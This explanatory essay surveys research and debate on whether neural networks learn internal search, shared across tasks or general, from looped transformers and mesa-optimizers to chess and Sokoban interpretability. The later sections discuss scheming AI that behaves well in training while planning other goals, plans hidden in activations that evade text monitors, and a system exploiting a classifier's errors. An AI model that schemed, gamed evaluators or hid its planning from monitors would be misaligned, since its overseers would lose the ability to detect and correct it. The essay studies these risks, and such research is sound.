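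Since all the facts were in the prompt, missing copies in the upper layers can't explain this failure. The models still had to learn to use the result of one lookup in another. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn this, but expects that a model just large enough for two steps would still fail at three. He recommends including reasoning examples early in pretraining, so that a model's internal states become suited to reasoning while it acquires knowledge. On this view, how well a model reasons without writing anything down depends largely on its pretraining.

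### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block. Like a recurrent network, it can repeat a step without another copy of the weights that perform it, but it still uses attention to read the whole text. Each extra pass takes more computation, so a looped model runs slower than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.

Looping through a model's layers seems to help reasoning much more than recall. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters to memorize facts, using either one pass through the layers or four. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter, as Allen-Zhu and Li had found for ordinary transformers. On a task that required reasoning, the looped models did better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters.

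*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found a similar difference in models with about 200 million parameters trained on 14 billion tokens of educational web text. The paper compared a looped model, in which each layer could repeat up to three times, with an ordinary model that had wider MLPs to match the parameter count. Looping reduced the error in predicting mathematical text by 22%, from 2.163 to 1.687 bits per byte. On commonsense questions, bits per byte fell by only 5%, and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.1%.

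Looping a model's layers can make up for having fewer parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematics problems, while an ordinary 24-layer model scored 29.3. Both used 24 layers of computation, but the looped model had half the parameters and was worse at predicting text. It had no such advantage on questions that tested memorized facts. Looping helped more when the prompt contained the relevant passage, which fits the idea that it improves how a model uses information rather than how it stores it.

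These comparisons show that models benefit from reusing layers, but not what the layers do on each pass. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of each fact they could read from the activations at successive depths. With 100,000 biographies, ordinary single-pass models reached half of their final score 92% of the way through their layers. Models with the same number of parameters reached half of theirs after 65% of their total computation when they looped four times, and after 61% when they looped eight times. Ordinary models also retrieved facts late when they had enough layers to match the looped models' total number of layer passes.

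Massoli and colleagues then studied how looped models with a block of four layers follow longer chains of facts. Each question gave a starting entity and a series of relations, and the model had to find the last entity without any intermediate answers. The intermediate entities became readable in the model's activations in the order of the chain. To test whether the model used them, they replaced the part of an activation that represented the current entity. The later entities and the final answer changed to match the replacement.

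In a further test, the replacement came from a chain that reached the same entity through a different relation and had the same relations left to follow. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases, so its next step apparently depended on the entity it had reached rather than the route it had taken. A planner needs the same property, since the best route onward from a town doesn't usually depend on which road the driver took to get there.

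One of these models reached 80% accuracy on chains of 12 facts in five loops, so it must often have followed more than one fact per loop. Its four layers may therefore contain some copies of the step that follows a fact, even though the model can reuse all four layers. Following a given chain is also much easier than search, because the question specifies every relation and the model never has to choose a path.

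### Written reasoning as a loop

An ordinary transformer can also form a loop by generating text. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a result from the highest layer can return to the lowest. In the route example, the model could extend its routes by one road, write down the new times, and use the same weights to extend the routes again. It would need only one copy of this step for a route of any length, as long as the text it generates fits in its context.

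When a model writes out the steps of a search, each token carries at most 17 bits back to the first layer, given a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Later passes can also read earlier activations through attention, but each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A model tracking thirty towns may therefore have to write a long list in every round of the search, whereas a looped transformer could pass the whole table on as activations.

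In the discussion of *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, one reader objected that long written reasoning already looks like a loop. The author agreed that models run in loops and can list several actions, rank them and choose one, but distinguished this from running an optimization algorithm inside a single forward pass. The distinction may matter little for capabilities, since both can find a plan, but it matters more for shared circuits, because writing lets a model search with weights that implement only one step of the search.

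Having a loop does not guarantee that a model will search well. Wang and colleagues gave two 2024 models, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now well out of date, a puzzle in which they had to infer from thousands of other facts whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. Guessing would be right a third of the time. With written reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo scored 31.3% and Gemini at most 12.0%, often because it responded that the question had no answer. A small transformer trained on the facts scored 99.3% without writing anything. It had done most of the search during training by working out most of the missing ages, so it could answer by looking up two ages and comparing them, without a search routine.

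Written reasoning gives all tasks the same loop, but the model could still use different circuits for each. For example, suppose a researcher finds an activation pattern that makes the model backtrack, or abandon a partial plan, when a road on its route is blocked. If strengthening the pattern also makes the model move a clashing meeting and undo a bad puzzle move, the three tasks share at least the decision to go back. The tasks share only a habit of wording if the model writes "wait" more often without changing its plan.

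Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, offers another way to test whether tasks share computation. If rewards for solving puzzles also improve route planning, the two tasks must have something in common, but it could be a habit of checking arithmetic or writing longer answers rather than a search routine. Allen-Zhu argues that training after pretraining tends to sharpen skills a model already has more than it adds missing ones. If so, transfer from puzzles to routes would depend largely on whether the model had already learned a skill that both tasks use during pretraining.

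### Width, depth and loops

Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how far they can search in one forward pass. The table starts with the five-layer route planner, in which each copy of the search step uses 2 million parameters.

| Change to the network | Steps per forward pass | Copies of the step in one planner | Parameters in those copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 million |
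| Twice the width | 5 | 5 | 10 million |
| Five more planning layers | 10 | 10 | 20 million |
| The same five layers, run twice | 10 | 5 | 10 million |
| One layer, run ten times | 10 | 1 | 2 million |

Widening a network, or adding experts to a mixture of experts, makes room for a second planner beside the first. This makes it easier to duplicate planning across tasks, but neither planner can look further ahead, because the added capacity doesn't provide more sequential steps.

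Extra depth allows longer searches but requires more copies of the search routine. It can also affect which tasks can share that routine. Suppose a network finishes processing a road map by layer 9 but needs until layer 12 to process a calendar. If the planner occupies layers 10 to 14, the network can use only its last two copies to schedule meetings. Additional layers could provide the missing steps, but they might hold a separate planner for meetings. As with the facts in the two-step questions, the network would contain the routine, but in layers too early for the second task to use.

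A loop removes this problem, because a task that is not ready on the first pass can use the planner on the next. But loops also reduce the number of parameters that tasks save by sharing. In the original example, one planner for three tasks took 13 million parameters, including 3 million for translation into a common format, and three separate planners took 30 million. If each planner needs only one copy of its step, the shared design takes 5 million parameters and the separate planners take 6 million, so the saving falls from 17 million to 1 million. A wide looped block could then hold a separate step for each task and run all of them on every pass.

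## Forecasts of a single learned search process in frontier systems

Some researchers expect frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at any given time, to contain one learned search process that handles most kinds of problem. The full inference from sharing to this forecast has four steps:

1. Training favours routines that many tasks can share.
2. Search is one of these routines.
3. One general search serves many kinds of problem better than several searches that are each tuned to one kind.
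4. The general search takes its goal as an input.

Someone can accept some of these steps and reject others. For example, a route planner that works for any destination takes its goal as an input, but its search is still narrow if it can't schedule a meeting.

The experiments with small networks support the first step only under certain conditions, such as when the variety of tasks grows with the network. Whether search is one of the shared routines is a separate question that researchers were already debating in 2019.

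### Search as a compressed policy

Most later writers respond to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. The paper uses the term mesa-optimizer for a learned algorithm that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the network. This objective can differ from the training objective.

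The paper uses a simple model to explain why varied environments might produce such an algorithm. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of these bits on building a search that contributes x bits every time the network runs, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

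(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an invented example, suppose P is 10,000 and building a search worth x bits takes x² bits. The table shows the best choice of x for three environments.

| Kinds of situation | Bits from search | Bits from tuning, per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

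With 10 kinds of situation, search makes almost no difference. With 200, it is best to spend the whole budget on it.

The model leaves out two things that could reverse this result. It assumes that tuning for one situation is useless in every other, whereas a rule such as "take the motorway" works in thousands of towns. It also assumes that building a search takes the same number of bits however varied the situations are, which ignores the bits needed to translate roads, calendars and tiles into a common format. If translation took 50 bits for each of 100 situations, the total with search would fall from 125 to 75, below the total without search. The paper acknowledges that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

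The paper's other main argument is about compression. A general method for solving mazes can have a shorter description than a list of every turn through one long maze. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might find the general method even if the training data contain only one maze. Similarly, chess has far too many positions to list, but a single strategy of looking ahead, guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them.

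The paper also gives reasons why training might not produce search. A penalty on running time would favour rules worked out in advance over search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so training may never complete a search process unless the partly built version is already useful.

One source of compression in the paper is limited capacity, since training optimizes the performance of a model of a given size. The spare-capacity argument has a similar premise, that scarce capacity causes sharing. If scarcity were the main source of compression, the case for learned search would weaken as models grew.

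### Whether larger models are simpler

Hubinger addressed this problem by arguing from double descent that larger models are simpler once they fit their training data perfectly. He suspected that they would prove simpler if researchers could measure only their "essential complexity" rather than the description length of their weights, which contain a lot of noise. He accepted that a larger model can be more complex before it reaches zero training error.

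Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent happens in some situations but doubted that it happens in most realistic ones. He also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data, so behavior beyond the interpolation threshold would not matter. He thought the case for learned search should not depend on double descent, since humans are also "underparameterized" in this sense and still count as mesa-optimizers.

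The storage estimates for language models support Shah's position, since a model such as Llama 3 8B is far too small to fit its training data exactly. Hubinger's argument does not directly apply to such a model, even if the model has more than enough capacity for several planners.

Another commenter, samsamoa, pointed out that the double descent peak disappears if training stops once performance on held-out data stops improving. Hubinger replied that the broader lesson was that larger models have better inductive biases, meaning that, of the solutions that fit the training data, training is more likely to produce a good one.

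John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or having a short description, a distinction that also matters for weight decay. He added that a network can be compressible without being compressed. For example, an engineer might be able to replace a network's separate planners for roads, calendars and tiles with one general planner, but until that happens the network has no general planner to apply to a new kind of problem. Double descent experiments measure accuracy, which does not show whether training has compressed the network in this way.

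*You Are What You Eat* (2025) reviews singular learning theory, a more recent mathematical theory that provides some support for a preference for simplicity. The theory describes models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, and it predicts that Bayesian inference will sometimes favour a simpler model over a more accurate but more complex one. This preference would not require zero training error. However, gradient descent may not behave like Bayesian inference, and a preference for simplicity favours search only if search is the simpler solution.

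### The cost of running a search

Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that the compression argument ignores how much computation a program needs to run. Programmers often write short programs that search, because their own time is worth more than the computer's. Gradient descent adjusts a network that has a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example was a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If such a network uses computation to evaluate candidate plans, it has less left for applying good rules of thumb.

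Vendrov also thought evolution was a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce. A genome can't specify every connection in a brain, so evolution had to produce compact instructions for building the brain. Training sets every weight directly, so it has no such limit.

He made an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. In the planning example, scrambled tiles may offer few shortcuts, while roads have motorways and signposts. If he is right, a network might learn to search for tile solutions but use rules of thumb for routes. Its search would then be narrow, developed only for problems where methods that need less computation fail.

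In a later discussion, Vendrov questioned whether large models are compact. He argued that if they were, developers should be able to reproduce GPT-3's abilities with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, but in practice performance dropped sharply after about a twofold reduction. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution would already be very easy to find if half of the directions in parameter space could vary freely. These directions might also be combinations of parameters, in which case developers could not remove them by deleting individual parameters.

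Bushnaq also described calculations in which networks with fewer and smaller independent features have broader optima, so their parameters can change more without raising the loss. If training tends to find broad optima, it may favour features that several tasks can share. This reasoning supports weaker conclusions about a whole planner, because a planner needs features arranged in a particular sequence.

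### Reusable heuristics and subproblems

In response to Vendrov, johnswentworth argued that a search process can reuse its heuristics for many goals. Someone planning a trip to a grocery store might begin with the tightest constraint. If free time is scarce, they look for a gap in the calendar and then pick whichever store is nearby. Settling the time first also helps with meetings, workouts and holidays, because this heuristic depends on the person's circumstances rather than on the goal. Such reuse makes generality easier to achieve than Vendrov assumed.

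This supports one search per environment more strongly than one search for everything. Straight-line distance helps find a route to any destination on a road map, but it does not help with scheduling. To handle both, a single search would need a general way to produce heuristics, such as dropping constraints, and a common format for representing both problems so that it could apply this method to each.

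johnswentworth's other argument is that search is recursive. A planner can use the same method for each leg of a long trip, but only if the destination is an input. This is a good reason to expect a changeable goal, because it would be useful during training even if the network's overall goal never changed. But the goals in this example are all towns, so although recursion explains why a route planner might accept any destination, it doesn't explain why the planner would also accept a different kind of goal, such as a timetable.

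Vendrov wrote that the post had made learned search seem substantially more likely to him. He still rejected the compression argument, saying that weight decay favours small weights rather than short descriptions.

### Problems that nobody has seen before

Thane Ruthenis gave another reason to expect general-purpose search, which johnswentworth agreed was missing from his post. An agent in the real world often faces problems unlike any it has met, so it can't have memorized the right responses. If failure is fatal, this directly favors generality, whether or not general solutions are compact. Ruthenis thought machine learning already creates similar pressure because training rarely repeats examples. The pressure would be stronger if agents had to succeed in entirely new environments.

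But new examples need not contain new kinds of problem. Below the task-diversity threshold in the regression experiments, fresh examples of the same tasks pushed the network towards memorizing those tasks. Failures on problems outside the training data also don't affect the loss. Ruthenis's argument therefore applies best to training that keeps introducing new kinds of task, such as reinforcement learning across many environments.

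Another commenter, Nathan Helm-Burger, suggested testing whether an agent can invent heuristics for a new task or only reuse a few it already has. Inventing a useful rule for an unfamiliar puzzle would be better evidence of general search than solving many familiar puzzles.

### The cost of a goal slot

A scheming AI system behaves well during training while secretly planning to pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that many more goals would lead to it than to honest cooperation, so training will probably produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argued that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalize. Far more functions fit only the training data than also fit new data, yet networks usually generalize well.

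Belrose and Pope also questioned the view of goals behind the argument. They define goal realism as the view that goals are the basic explanation of what a system does. A system might then have a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in it. Goal reductionism is the view that describing a goal just summarizes patterns in behaviour. On this view, a system learns many heuristics that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to describe the result as a goal.

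They argued that a goal slot adds work. A planner that can optimize routes for any purpose has to keep track of tolls, hills and scenery, while one that only minimizes driving time can ignore the scenery and use shortcuts that work only for that goal. This work is harder to avoid when the training data contain many goals. A language model asked for the fastest route in one conversation and the prettiest in another needs both kinds of information. It may still have separate circuits for the two requests, so varied instructions make a goal slot more useful but do not guarantee one.

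Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any general sense. Belrose and Pope imagined a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The choice depends on both the classifier and the plans the language model tends to propose. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They thought it would be unlikely to choose plans to blackmail the administrators or hack the server.

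In a 2024 reply to the essay, johnswentworth, a leading proponent of the forecast, objected that training a system as a whole can still produce separate modules, as evolution did in organisms. But he thought the criticism of goal realism was probably mostly true of language models, though not of humans. He also doubted, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is a compact solution in current architectures, and therefore that the forecast would hold for ordinary transformers. He expected most of the danger to come from importantly different architectures.

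Steven Byrnes defended a version of the counting argument in a reply written after GPT-5's release. He argued that counting and simplicity lead to the same conclusion, because leaving a system's goal unspecified takes less information than specifying helpfulness, and most of the goals the system could then have would be bad. He accepted that scheming may not be a good way to think about current language models. He treats the goal as something that can vary while the rest of the system stays the same, a view that Belrose and Pope reject. Evidence about how networks represent goals therefore matters for this debate, which continued in May 2026 with *counting arguments in ai safety*.

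### Search in game-playing networks

Researchers have found signs of learned search in networks trained to play a single game. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single forward pass.

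Researchers gave a chess-playing neural network difficult puzzles in which only one first move wins. They took the layer 10 activations for the square where the player's second move should land and replaced them with activations from a slightly altered position. This reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. A simple classifier could also predict the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

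These tests followed one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looked ahead depended strongly on the position.

Leela's components appear to be specialized for chess. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 attention heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for a bishop and 29 for a rook, and these would not help a network with a task such as scheduling meetings. The heads are spread fairly evenly across the layers, as one would expect if a transformer needs a new copy of a step for each stage of a search.

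Leela's look-ahead does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles that the network solved in its middle layers but answered wrongly at the end. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers favoured safer moves, often rejecting a winning sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This result supports Belrose and Pope's view that an internal search need not explain what a system does.

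The most detailed description of a learned search comes from research on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that an agent trained on the game made internal plans, although its designers had given it no explicit model of the game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how such a network plans.

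The network is recurrent and stores its plans in groups of activations, with each group standing for a direction of movement. A high value at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take its place. If several paths remain, the strongest suppresses the others.

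Taufeeque and colleagues found that deleting the stored values in the 59 groups that hold plans lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 groups. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and a network trained on 10-by-10 boards could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

The researchers consider the network an example of a mesa-optimizer. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the values in the network's plans do not include this penalty. The network selects short paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner. A learned search can thus behave roughly as its training reward requires while representing something different from that reward.

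The Sokoban network can search for plans in different levels because it takes the positions of the boxes and targets as inputs. But its activations represent plans as movements on a grid, and it cannot take a timetable as input. Leela and the Sokoban network were each trained on a single game, so studying them could not show whether training on several kinds of problem produces one search process or several.

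Small transformers can also learn search outside games. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* trained them to find connections in networks of points, and they succeeded when the training examples had the right distribution. The training data can therefore determine whether a model learns to search at all, which it must do before it can share search across tasks.

Researchers have found planning in language models, but not a general planner. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that models in the Qwen-3 family had short-range planning abilities that varied between tasks. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied three model families. In all three, representations suited to planning appeared at line breaks as models grew, but their strength and the layers that held them varied considerably. According to *searching for searching for search*, finding general search in a model would be a warning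 shot and would give researchers a system to test further.

### Search that a model writes out

Shah had expected strong selection for efficiency to favour heuristics over internal search, but models that reason in text have complicated this argument. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which improve their answers by reasoning at length, Ruthenis remarked that Shah's view now looked ironic, since developers were enthusiastic about a form of search that uses a lot of compute.

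Shah stood by his view. He had always expected longer thinking to help, but he distinguished this from having an explicit internal goal that someone could find and replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal and was uncertain about later superintelligent ones. He agreed that users can redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the program that evaluates candidate answers. If that remained true all the way to superintelligence, he said, it would suggest that dangerous misalignment had not arisen.

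The two views are compatible because a model can search effectively by writing, even without such an internal goal. Vendrov's point about a fixed budget is also weaker here, because the model can use more computation by writing more.

### One search process can serve many goals

A system with a unified search would not necessarily have one persistent goal. The same planner could minimize driving time in one conversation and scheduling conflicts in the next. It would pursue the same goal everywhere only if another part of the network always supplied that goal. Conversely, three narrow planners could all get their goal from one shared representation, such as an estimate of what the user will approve of.

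Scheming requires a goal that lasts beyond a single task, an understanding of how training works and the ability to plan around it. Evidence about shared search mainly concerns the ability to plan. It is also relevant to how easily developers could find and change a system's goals, but it does not show what those goals will be.

### Conditional forecasts

The outcome will probably depend on how developers build and train their systems. The conditions below can overlap. For example, a developer might add loops to a model that also reasons in writing.

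If model size grows faster than task diversity, the most likely result is a larger number of narrow searches and stored rules, some of which duplicate each other. Extra width makes memorizing easier, and extra experts provide room for separate circuits without allowing longer searches. Such a system might plan well in software and poorly in an unfamiliar field. Scheming would require planning skills that apply to deceiving its developers, and its other tasks might not teach those. A sudden general ability to scheme would therefore be less likely, but safety tests would also be less informative, because good behaviour on programming tasks would be weak evidence about a separate circuit for negotiation.

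If model size and task diversity both grow, tasks should share more concepts and short procedures. A single search process shared across tasks also becomes more plausible, but mainly for tasks that are easy to express in a common format. A model that learned a better way to backtrack from programming could then use it to improve a plan to deceive someone, even if its training data contained no deception. This would strengthen the part of the scheming argument that concerns ability.

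More varied training tasks could also make some unintended goals less likely. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. But more variety might not expose a scheming model because, as Byrnes pointed out, a capable schemer gives the right answers throughout training whatever its goal is.

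**If architectures gain loops**, learned search becomes more likely, because a network can repeat a step without learning it again in every layer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicted that networks able to store and reuse intermediate results would favour search, and the recurrent Sokoban planner fits this prediction. The effect on unified search is less certain, because a looped planner is small and duplicating it would add few parameters, although a shared one would learn from more examples.

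Loops could make scheming harder to detect, because a model could develop longer plans in its activations without writing them down. They would also weaken one argument against scheming. Byrnes accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a system has to track both the truth and its false story, but the extra passes through a loop would provide that computation. Developers would then have a greater need for methods that read plans directly from activations, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban.

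**If search stays in written reasoning**, a model could search for solutions to very different problems without a unified search circuit, because the text would provide the loop and a common format. The prompt would usually set the goal, so developers could change it without finding a part of the network that holds it.

If a model has to write out its long plans, a long deceptive plan would appear in the text, where a monitor might catch it. This protection depends on how much the model can plan without writing and whether the text reflects what it is doing. The Qwen-3 models already do a little unwritten planning when they choose between "a" and "an". Leela's forgotten puzzles suggest another risk, that a model could work out an acceptable plan and still act differently because of a preference that isn't in the plan.
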